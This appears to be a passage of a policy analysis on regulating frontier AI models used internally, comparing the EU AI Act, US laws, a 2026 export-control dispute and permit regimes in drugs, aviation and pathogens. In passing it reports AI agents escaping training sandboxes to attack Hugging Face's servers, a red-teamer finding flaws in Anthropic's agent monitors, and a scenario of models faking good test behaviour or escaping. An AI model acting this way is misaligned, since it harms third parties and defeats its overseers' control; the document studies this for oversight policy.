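Apollo Research cites Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, which treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. Almost any serious internal use involves tools and permissions, so most internal models would count. The argument is reasonable, but recitals help courts interpret a law without binding them. The same recital also exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes that aren't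 essential to anything it supplies to others. However, it says that models with systemic risk, the Act's term for roughly the most capable ones, should always be subject to the duties. This makes it more likely than not that the Act covers at least frontier models used internally.

Two exclusions could still take internal use out of the Act. One covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. If "service" includes internal service, this exclusion ends when the company's staff start to rely on the model. The other covers AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A developer might claim it for a model that does only AI research. Apollo Research thinks this claim would fail if the research leads to a product, because the Act contrasts scientific with product-oriented research, and EU chemicals law uses "scientific"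 for small experiments in controlled conditions. The exclusion would probably cover a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks, but probably not one that writes the training code for next year's chatbot, although the Commission could decide that "scientific" includes large-scale research.

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary from May 2026 on largely the same provisions, still calls the question open. Even on the broad reading, the Act excludes testing and development. That exclusion has no clear limits, and it could cover much of the training and evaluation in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. Where the Act does apply, the company must assess risks and keep records, but it doesn't need approval to start using the model.

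### Three gaps in the rules for internal use

The European dispute is an instance of what Kwon and Casper call scope ambiguity, where it is unclear whether a rule applies to an internal model. The California and New York laws avoid this problem by naming internal use, but neither defines "extensively". They set no number of users, hours or tasks at which the review becomes due. A company must decide for itself whether ten engineers trying a model for a week is enough or whether it takes a thousand relying on it every day, and it has some reason to decide late.

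The second gap comes from assessing a model at fixed moments. A company that sells a model has to give customers something fairly stable, so it releases numbered versions that a regulator could check one at a time. It has no such need to keep an internal model stable. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that the company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools in February. By March the system may be able to do much more than it could when the company assessed it, even though each change was too small to trigger a new assessment. Quarterly summaries would eventually cover the result, but the company would choose how to describe it. The Code of Practice ties reassessment to changes in the model instead of to the calendar, which should work better, though the company still judges whether a change is big enough.

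The third gap is that regulators get little information about models that companies use only internally. When a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it, so regulators hear things the company hasn't told them. Internal use produces few such signals. A regulator may have the power to demand documents about an internal model, but it has to know that the model exists before it can ask. Under New York's registration requirement, officials learn which companies to watch but not which models those companies run. In both states officials receive summaries rather than the underlying test results, and neither law gives them an independent way to check what they are told. In Europe companies have to submit detailed model reports only for models they put on the market, so for an internal model regulators mainly see a general description of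 the company's safety procedures.

Kwon and Casper exaggerate a little when they write that internal use generates no signals at all, since Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own servers. But Hugging Face was the victim, and it noticed the attack after the harm had begun.

A law that required approval for internal use of an AI model would have the same trouble as laws that require disclosure. It would have to define when testing ends and use begins, and which changes need a new permit. Regulators would also have to detect companies that never applied. Pharmacists and patients would see an unapproved drug on sale, but an unapproved model running in a company's own data centre may be known only to the people who work there.

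### The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licence requirement, his administration demanded that Anthropic get a licence. Anthropic had just released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards against misuse in hacking and other areas. Mythos 5 was the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, for a smaller group of customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Another company then claimed to have got past the model's safeguards, which alarmed officials.

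On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

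The two sides disagreed about the danger. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the reported trick amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. It argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government had given it only verbal evidence, and outsiders can't check who was right.

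The Commerce Department had no AI licensing law to rely on, so it used export controls. American law restricts the export of certain technology, and showing such technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The department can also privately notify a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two problems with using these powers on a chatbot. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that authority. One of the rules Lutnick cited also concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, but his demand covered every foreigner.

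The government might answer that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rules cover source code but not finished programs, even though engineers can work backwards from a program to its source code. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

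By then the two sides were negotiating daily. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, 18 days after his first letter, he withdrew the controls on both models.

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 during the same weeks. It showed the government the models first and, at the government's request, initially released them only to a small group of partners on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at around 20 organisations, all approved by the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said it should not become the long-term default. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, then examined the models while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July.

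Axios's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given the model a green light. A White House official objected that "No such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release their models.

### Whether the voluntary scheme had become compulsory

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued that the order of 2 June had set up a de facto licensing regime in which nobody knew the requirements for a licence. He made the argument in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in late June with a note that it did not represent OpenAI's views. The government had no safety standard for models as capable as Mythos, so he expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had one.

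There is a good case for his description. Anthropic released a model after officials had asked it to wait, and then could not offer it for 18 days. Two weeks after Lutnick's letter, OpenAI received a similar request and complied. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path. A company can read that as a threat even if nobody intended one.

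The order's disclaimer gives less protection than the White House official suggested. It says only that the order's section on frontier models doesn't authorise a licensing requirement. It doesn't limit powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers.

But Fable 5 was already on sale when Commerce acted, so Anthropic had not needed anyone's approval to launch it. Commerce was using a power to stop a model after its release, on doubtful legal grounds. OpenAI did wait, though it described the delay as its own choice. Ball's prediction was also too pessimistic. Commerce withdrew the controls on Fable 5 within days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, almost a month before the administration finished its framework. Officials could evidently agree to a general release without the finished standard Ball thought they needed.

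In practice, OpenAI probably did need the government's agreement for those two weeks. A power to stop a product can become something like prior approval once companies are frightened enough to ask first. But this lasts only while they stay frightened, and it gives them no published test to pass and no deadline for an answer. Kessler told the committee that officials sending such letters don't necessarily consult the other departments that review an ordinary export licence.

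The episode is also weak evidence about backlogs. There was no long line of applications, and GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited release, compared with a ten-month target for a standard drug review. A shortage of expertise may still have played a part. Ball wrote that senior officials had dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and that the office's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. If so, the reviewers best placed to judge the models were idle for some of the time, and hiring more would not have helped while the order stood.

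### Whether the June demand reached internal use

Unlike a market approval rule, the June demand applied inside the company. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models, even if they worked in the United States. This may have been the demand's soundest part legally, because some employees handle the model's weights, while customers see only its answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay says that access to weights probably does count as a release of technology. Mayer Brown adds that, on a broad reading, foreign staff who develop or maintain AI infrastructure could also trigger the licence requirement.

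This could be a serious restriction for an AI laboratory that hires internationally. Lutnick lifted it for Mythos 5 on 26 June, when he exempted Anthropic's foreign staff along with the trusted organisations. His letter did not mention Fable 5, so the restriction on that version lasted until 30 June.

Even so, the demand was very different from a permit for internal deployment, because it depended on who was using a model rather than what the model was doing. A French engineer would have needed a licence to ask one question. American employees could legally have kept using both models to write code or design experiments for the next one, though it is unclear whether they did, because Anthropic announced that it was removing access for all users. Nobody had to show that the company's sandboxes were secure or that it was monitoring its agents, so an American engineer could have complied while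 running thousands of badly contained agents.

The demand shows that a government can restrict internal use overnight with a law that Congress did not write for AI. A court might not have upheld the demand, but Anthropic complied immediately.

### Bills before Congress

In a briefing on the June order, the consultancy EY thinks that a requirement to clear models before release would probably need an act of Congress, except where the government is the customer. Congress has several proposals but has passed none.

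The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme and forbid them to deploy a model if they don't comply. Officials could ask for code, training data and weights. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so Kwon and Casper point out that the ban would not apply to a model kept inside the company, however capable it was. The ban would not have covered the internal OpenAI model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face, though OpenAI might have had to hand over documents about the model if the Department of Energy had known to ask for them.

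A bipartisan group of senators has been negotiating a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report on the talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. By mid-September the senators had not published a text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests.

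If the bill lets a developer release a model unless the government objects within, say, 30 days, a shortage of reviewers could delay the release by no more than 30 days. If the developer must wait for approval however long it takes, the bill would create the conditions for a backlog like the FDA's. It is unclear from the reported terms which rule would apply. The terms also concern release, so they wouldn't affect internal deployment unless the duty to prevent catastrophes covered it.

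The November elections have made legislation more likely but haven't yet changed the law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January, when any bills the old one has not passed will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The Democratic majorities are too small to override a presidential veto, so a licensing law would still need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

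Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, perhaps without Jay Obernolte, the Republican colleague who wrote it with her. The new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict, and it would require companies to report more safety incidents. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. That work happens almost entirely inside AI companies, before any release. Outside auditors would see some of it, but under the reported terms a company would not need their approval to start the work.

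## Permits that apply during development in other industries

None of the AI laws and bills described so far makes a company get approval before it trains a model or uses one internally. In other industries, though, permits can address harm that arises before anything is sold. American regulators require permission for some kinds of research, even by organisations that have nothing to sell.

### Giving a new drug to people

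A drug company needs the FDA's agreement years before it applies to sell a drug. It must file an investigational new drug application (IND) before it gives a new drug to people. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* exempts drugs meant only for use in test tubes or laboratory animals, so the company can invent a molecule, make it and test it in rats without an IND.

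The application to the FDA describes the planned trial and what the company already knows about the drug. If the FDA does not object within 30 days of receiving it, the trial may begin. A first trial usually involves 20 to 80 people, and the last trials usually involve several hundred to several thousand.

The FDA can object by ordering a clinical hold, which delays a planned trial or suspends one in progress. During a hold, no new subject may receive the drug, and people already taking it must normally stop. The agency can order a hold if the trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the doctors running it are unqualified, or if the application lacks the information needed to judge the risk. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives the example of a trial that would dose all the volunteers at once with a drug that could cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction. In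 serious cases the FDA can terminate the IND, and the company must then end its trials and recall or dispose of the unused drug.

Under the 30-day rule, a shortage of reviewers lets most new trials begin on time but with less scrutiny. FDA's *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3*, which explains the rules as the agency adopted them in 1987, concedes that reviewers get little time to decide. Once the FDA has ordered a hold, however, the trial can't go ahead until the agency replies to the company's complete response. The agency is supposed to reply within 30 days, but the hold continues if the reply is late. Understaffing could therefore prolong existing holds.

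An illegal drug trial is hard to hide because it usually involves doctors, a hospital and subjects. A company that hopes to sell the drug must also eventually show the FDA its trial data. Someone who cares less about approval can hide a trial more easily. In 2013 William Halford, a scientist at Southern Illinois University, injected people with an experimental herpes vaccine in hotel rooms without the FDA's permission. Kaiser Health News revealed the injections in 2017.

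### Flights, reactors and pathogens

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes similar permits in other industries. A company can design and build a new aircraft without a certificate, but it needs an experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before a research flight. It must tell the agency roughly how many flights it plans, or how long the tests will take, and where the aircraft will fly. The certificate limits the aircraft to research flights in that area, away from densely populated places. An unpermitted flight is easy to notice because the aircraft has to take off somewhere and other pilots can see it.

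The builder of a nuclear reactor needs a construction permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before work begins and an operating licence before the reactor runs. Officials are likely to notice a reactor under construction. These requirements apply to test reactors as well as to those that generate electricity for sale.

A laboratory must register with the Department of Health and Human Services before it may possess certain dangerous pathogens, such as the Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, whatever it wants them for. It must submit plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and the Attorney General must assess the security risk it poses.

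Unregistered pathogens are much harder to find than aircraft or reactors. Officials must authorise transfers between laboratories, so they have a record of the legal supply, but someone could carry an unrecorded vial in a pocket. In December 2022 a city official in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse and found an unlicensed laboratory inside. Investigators later reported a freezer labelled "Ebola". According to a 2023 US House committee report, federal health officials declined to test the samples, so it is unclear whether the laboratory had anything that required registration.

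Manufacturers also need a permit to test unregistered pesticides in the field. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews earlier evidence of harm to people, plants and wildlife before it grants one.

| Activity | When the company needs permission | What it can do without that permission | If the agency is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial | Before the first dose to a person | Test-tube and animal work | The trial may start after 30 days, but a trial on hold stays on hold |
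| Research flight | Before the aircraft flies | Design and construction | The aircraft stays on the ground |
| Nuclear reactor | Before construction, and again before operation | Design | Construction or operation waits |
| Listed pathogen | Before possession | Work on unlisted microbes | The laboratory does without the pathogen |
| Pesticide trial | Before field tests, except on small plots | Laboratory and greenhouse tests | The field test waits |

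These permits apply from the point where an activity becomes dangerous, which may be long before anyone sells a product. An aircraft endangers people on the ground when it flies, so its developer needs a permit before the first test flight. A pathogen can escape from a laboratory that only stores it, so the government requires registration just to possess it.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* uses cases of permits required during development to argue that the lack of rules for internal AI use is out of line with practice in other dangerous industries. That claim is too strong for the evidence, because Apollo Research looked at seven fields and then concentrated on cases where people can use a product before its release and regulators oversee that use. Cases chosen this way show that early permits exist, but not that they are normal. Apollo Research gave most space to pathogens, chemicals and pesticides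 because accidents with them can spread quickly and widely, as it expects of AI, and moved aircraft and reactors to an appendix because their accidents are usually more local.

Apollo Research recommended that companies test AI models before using them internally, limit who may use them and let an independent board make the final decision. It did not propose a government permit, and it left possible government intervention for others to work out.

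### Products that stay inside the laboratory

The regulation of medical devices, one of the seven fields, has a gap much like the one for internal AI. A company that sells a diagnostic test kit to hospitals often needs the FDA's permission. But a laboratory that designs its own test and runs it only on its own premises has generally not needed permission, even when doctors rely on the results to choose a treatment.

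The exemption dates from the 1970s, when most laboratory-developed tests were simple and served small numbers of local patients. The FDA maintained that it had authority over the tests but chose not to use most of it. A separate federal programme already inspected the laboratories, and doctors valued being able to adapt a test quickly for a rare disease. Over time, large companies began using the same exemption to run complicated tests on samples from across the country.

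In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase out the exemption over four years. Laboratory groups sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down. He held that a laboratory's test is a professional service rather than a "device", and that Congress had dealt with laboratories in a different law. The FDA withdrew the rule that September.

There is some evidence that the exemption caused harm, though people dispute how much. In 2015 the FDA described 20 laboratory tests that it said had harmed or might have harmed patients. These included tests for ovarian cancer whose false alarms could lead surgeons to remove healthy ovaries. The Association for Molecular Pathology, whose members develop such tests, disputed the report. The best-known case is Theranos, which offered nearly all of its blood tests under the exemption and in 2016 voided two years of results from its own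 machines. But Theranos also deceived people about its technology, so it is hard to say whether it would have applied to the FDA honestly, or how much an honest application would have revealed.

The laboratory tests show that a rule about products can become less effective when companies find a way to make money without selling the product, and that a regulator may be unable to fix this by reading an old law more broadly. The European Commission could similarly be accused of reading the law too broadly if it applied the AI Act's duties for models "placed on the market" to a model that a company uses only internally. AI developers have even less outside scrutiny than laboratories, whose results go to doctors and patients who may notice errors.

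Chemical companies have a different exemption, for research. They normally have to notify the EPA before manufacturing a new chemical for commercial purposes, but not if they make only small quantities solely for research and development. There is no fixed weight limit, but the quantity can be no more than the research reasonably needs. Companies don't need the EPA's agreement to use the exemption, but they must still check the information they have for health risks and warn anyone who might be exposed.

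This exemption has a sensible rationale. Chemists make many substances that never become products, and a few grams in a laboratory can reach only a few people. *AI Behind Closed Doors* mentions no harm traced to the exemption, but it describes the rules and does not survey accidents.

The exemption ends once the company uses any of the chemical commercially for something other than research. Even a trial sale to a limited number of customers requires the EPA to agree that the sale poses no unreasonable risk. In its application, the company must state the largest amount it will make, how many people will receive the chemical and how many will be exposed to it.

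An exemption for small quantities would suit frontier AI poorly, because models are easy to copy and a single research model can act in many places at once, as one did in the attack on Hugging Face. A stronger case for exempting AI research would be that most training runs produce models too weak to do serious harm, but this would justify exempting only small models, not the most capable ones.

### Whether a training run can be regulated like a trial

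Market approval comes too late to prevent harm that occurs before release, a problem that a development permit could avoid. Governments already require permits at this earlier stage for drug trials, test flights and work with pathogens. That doesn't mean such a permit would work for AI, because drug trials and reactors have features that make them easier to supervise.

People in a drug trial agree to take part, know that they are taking an experimental drug, and can complain to a doctor, the FDA or a journalist if something goes wrong. The FDA knows whom it is protecting and can protect them by stopping the doses. A training run, by contrast, may endanger people who have nothing to do with it. Hugging Face's staff had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation, and they had no consent form telling them whom to contact when they found intruders on their servers.

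Trial permits also rely on companies wanting market approval, which would not help a regulator oversee internal AI models. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an IND exempts a drug from the approval it would otherwise need, so the company can lawfully ship it to the doctors running the trial. The company may not market the drug in the meantime, and it needs the FDA's written authorisation even to charge the people in the trial. It accepts these limits because it wants to sell the drug later. A company that builds a model only to speed up its own research has no later sale to protect, so a regulator would need some other way to make it comply. Pathogen registration and reactor permits are better precedents here because they don't depend on a future sale.

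Kwon and Casper also point out that regulators lack the kind of access to internal AI use that they have to nuclear plants and drug trials. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at plants who can see monitoring data in real time, and drug companies send the FDA their trial plans and results before and during testing.

This contrast exists partly because of the permits themselves. Inspectors can enter a nuclear plant because the law gives them access, and the FDA sees trial plans because nobody may start a trial without filing one. A permit for training could likewise require a developer to hand over its plans and records, which would remove much of the secrecy at companies that applied.

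A permit requirement would not deal with a company that trained a model without applying, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a model or storing photographs. This weakness is serious but not necessarily fatal. The government requires registration for pathogens even though a freezer full of them is easier to hide than a data centre, and accepts that it may not find every offender.

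### Detecting training through computing use

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that even if a developer does not report a large training run, the companies that supply its computing may notice, because training a frontier model takes so much equipment, electricity and money. If regulators could measure these, they might detect undeclared training.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If each chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run at that threshold would take about 29 days on 10,000 chips. A cloud provider would know that a customer had rented that many chips for a month, and it could report this even without seeing the model.

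Later changes to a model are much harder to spot. A change that needed a hundredth as much computing would take the same 10,000 chips about seven hours, or 100 chips a month. A developer could also divide a larger run among several providers so that none saw all of it, though this would probably slow the training. If the developer owned its data centre, there would be no outside provider to report anything, and a regulator would have to rely on chip sales, electricity use or inspections.

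Carpenter and Ezell recognise that the method depends on training remaining expensive. Better algorithms could let smaller organisations build capable models with less computing power, and a developer could move its work to a country with weaker rules. They see some hope in the possibility that training instead becomes so expensive that only a few large companies can afford it, which would leave regulators with fewer companies to watch.

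Even where monitoring computing use works, it reveals little about what a model is doing. Running a model for customers uses the same chips as training one, and reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model. A provider may be unable to tell training from customer use without looking at the software. The July evaluation at OpenAI probably used far less computing than a frontier training run, so an alarm set for large training runs would not have gone off. Outsiders already knew that OpenAI was training frontier models, but they didn't know that its agents had found a way onto the internet.

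A regulator would need access to the company itself to learn that. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose how much of the computing power for their internal AI use goes to models doing sensitive work such as AI research, how long those models work without human direction and how the company has tested its safeguards. Regulators or auditors could receive the sensitive parts in confidence. The paper also gives an example of what an outsider can find with better access. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and he found several new vulnerabilities that electricity bills would not have revealed.

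## Whether delaying release slows AI development

Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months and immediately starts training the next one. A law then adds a three-month review before each release. The public gets the first model in month 9 instead of month 6, and the second in month 15 instead of month 12, but the company still finishes two models a year because its researchers and computers keep working during the review.

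If the review must instead come before each training run, the company waits three months and then trains for six. Each cycle takes nine months, so the company finishes one and a third models a year instead of two, a cut of one third. In general, if training takes *T* months and review takes *r* months, a company finishes 12/*T* models a year when the review comes before release and 12/(*T* + *r*) when it comes before training.

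The one-third cut assumes that the company can't apply for its next training permit while a run is under way. If it could, the review would overlap with the training and the cycle might stay at six months. A regulator could prevent most of that overlap by requiring test results from the finished model before allowing the next run.

### When the backlog grows

A review of fixed length delays each release by the same amount, but a shortage of reviewers can make the delay grow. In the earlier example, an office could review four models a year while developers submitted six, and after three years a newly finished model had to wait 18 months for its review to start. Suppose the six models come from three companies that each finish two a year. By the time that model's review starts, its developer has finished three newer ones. After six years of shortage, the wait has doubled to three years, but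 the companies are still training models at the same pace, so the developer finishes six newer ones during the wait.

A backlog of applications for training permits would stop growing, because a company that is waiting to train isn't finishing models and filing new applications. If three companies share four permits a year equally, and training a model takes six months, each company gets a permit every nine months and waits three months between training runs, however long the shortage lasts.

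| One of the three companies, after three years | No review | Three-month review before release | Growing backlog before release | Three-month review before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Models released | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait for release once a model is finished | None | 3 months | About 18 months | None |

The public gets four models from this company under either a growing release backlog or a training review, but under the backlog the company has two more models it can use internally. It might withdraw its older applications and submit only its newest model, which would shorten the wait but not slow its training.

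### How a late release could still slow a developer

While a drug maker waits for approval, it can't sell its drug, and the drug doesn't help its chemists discover the next one. An AI company also loses sales while a model waits for approval, but it can use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor. So if delaying release slows AI development, it must do so indirectly, most likely by reducing the money available for development.

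In his Hyperdimensional essay, Dean Ball argued that companies recover a significant part of a frontier model's enormous cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Every week of delay shortens that period, and a company that earns less has less to spend on its next training run.

How much the company loses depends on whether its competitors have to wait too. If they don't, its model may be out of date by the time it comes out. If everyone waits three months, the model still spends a few months among the leading models, only later, and the company loses about three months of extra income once, when the rule starts. A growing backlog costs more, because the company in the table pays to train six models but sells only four. That would eventually give it a reason to train fewer.

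Amodei has described the kind of loss Ball had in mind. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic, quotes him as writing in October that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic still raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, which it completed on 19 November, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

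Ball was more worried about investors losing confidence in the whole industry. Companies are building $100 billion data centres on the assumption that they can sell AI to customers around the world, and he thought nobody would build them to serve only 100 or so companies chosen by the US government. If investors expected such a restriction to last, they would fund fewer data centres, which would slow development. This seems the most plausible way for a release rule to have a large effect. But Ball was writing about an open-ended restriction, and investors would have much less to fear from a review limited to three months.

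Releasing a model also uses computing power. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites a 2025 estimate that 44% of OpenAI's computing went to running models. A company forced to postpone a release could use the chips it had set aside for new customers for research instead. It would still need some of its chips to run older models for existing customers.

Late release also deprives a company of feedback from users. Ball argues that developers can't design good safeguards without seeing how large numbers of people use a model. Fable 5 came out with very tight restrictions, and he expected experience with real users to let Anthropic loosen them without making the model less safe. Losing this feedback might slow work on safeguards more than work on capabilities, because a company can measure progress in mathematics or coding with its own tests but can't easily anticipate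 everything users will try.

A release delay could slow a developer's competitors more than the developer itself. Once a model is public, other companies can use it in their own research or train their models on its answers. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a June 2026 post on a blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes this help to competitors as plausibly the biggest drawback of public release. A release delay might therefore appeal to someone who wants the whole industry to slow down, but it would also extend the leading company's lead.

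### The gap between internal and public models

Despite that drawback, *Beware delaying public deployment* recommends against delaying public release unless development and internal use slow down too. The post is mainly about the risk of AI systems taking over, or helping a small group to do so. In its scenario, a company uses a model internally for AI research. Each model helps to build a more capable successor and partly shapes its aims. The catastrophe might come only after a much later model reaches the public, but a check before that release could be too late. The model might be able to fake good behaviour in tests or escape from the company, and competition would put great pressure on officials to let the company release such a useful model.

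Delaying a release also keeps everyone outside the company from seeing what AI can do. Outside safety researchers have to work with weaker models, and the company's staff have abilities that nobody else has. For models nearly capable of automating AI research, the post proposes reversing the usual order, so that companies release a model to the public before using it for their own AI research.

The post is tentative, and it concedes that delaying the release of the first models that could help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, would probably reduce the risk in the short term. It also acknowledges that a release delay might be a political step towards restricting internal use. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, call the period before release an "adaptation buffer", in which cybersecurity firms could use a new model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers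 get hold of it.

The faster models improve, the further a release delay puts the public behind. If models gain ten points a year on some measure of ability, a three-month delay leaves the public two and a half points behind. If internal use of AI doubles the pace of research, the same delay leaves the public five points behind. The gap in ability can therefore widen even if the delay stays the same length, and a growing backlog would widen it further.

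The dates of a few internal models are public. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to the post. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, say that Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. Even then only selected partners could use it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition. Delaney and Acharya reported that the public would not get that model for months. They expected companies to keep more of their best models to themselves as AI became useful in research, since releasing such a model would give competitors the same help.

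These examples show the length of the gap in weeks or months, but not the difference in ability. They mostly arose without a permit requirement. A mandatory review would lengthen the gap only if it took longer than the testing and refinement that companies already do before release.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The case against release delays is much stronger if internal models greatly speed up research. Most published figures on this speedup come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, up from a few per cent before early 2025, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

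OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 days for every eight-hour day a person worked in the research organisation. The median researcher was then using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The company also said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

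These figures measure how much AI the researchers use and how much code they produce, not how fast the models improve. In the six months before the report, people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal. OpenAI doesn't expect research as a whole to speed up as much as these measures suggest, because the work that AI can't do takes up a growing share of researchers' time.

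If coding takes half of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes coding eight times faster, the other half of the work still takes as long as before. Development then takes about 56% of the original time, so the company develops models only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would at most double the pace.

Some evidence supports an effect of about this size. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that a METR study in November found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If that is right, the gain is large, and a company keeps all of it while its newest model waits for permission to go on sale. But one near-doubling doesn't establish that research will keep accelerating. Each new model would have to raise the pace again, by enough to overcome whatever is still holding research back.

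In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer, one of his reasons for wanting to slow it down. A few months is too short a time to tell a lasting acceleration from a burst of good results. Two months later, he said that models could not yet build their successors without human involvement but might soon be able to.

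### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their own development in 2026, and they did so by restricting training and internal use.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned run |
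| OpenAI, from 7 August | Many uses of Astra in research until they met new security rules | Research on other models | Varied from one project to another |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Not reported | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | The start of training for its next model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks, until January |

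OpenAI's first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July the company shut down the service that ran the sandboxes for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced the two-week pause on 18 August, said that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then, while smaller-scale training continued, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported. Even after training resumes, OpenAI's new system for monitoring models uses computing power, which the company estimates at roughly 20% of that used by the work it monitors.

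OpenAI's restrictions on Astra provide the best evidence of how a developer responds when it can't use one model freely. On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities, and it required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. In the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% over the following week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

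OpenAI says researchers found other uses for the chips. A week's figures from one company can't establish how much the change slowed progress, since experiments on a weaker model may teach researchers less. But the figures suggest that even a training permit, if required only for the most capable model, would slow development less than the nine-month cycle implies. During the three-month wait, the company could run smaller experiments and have better methods ready when the permit came.

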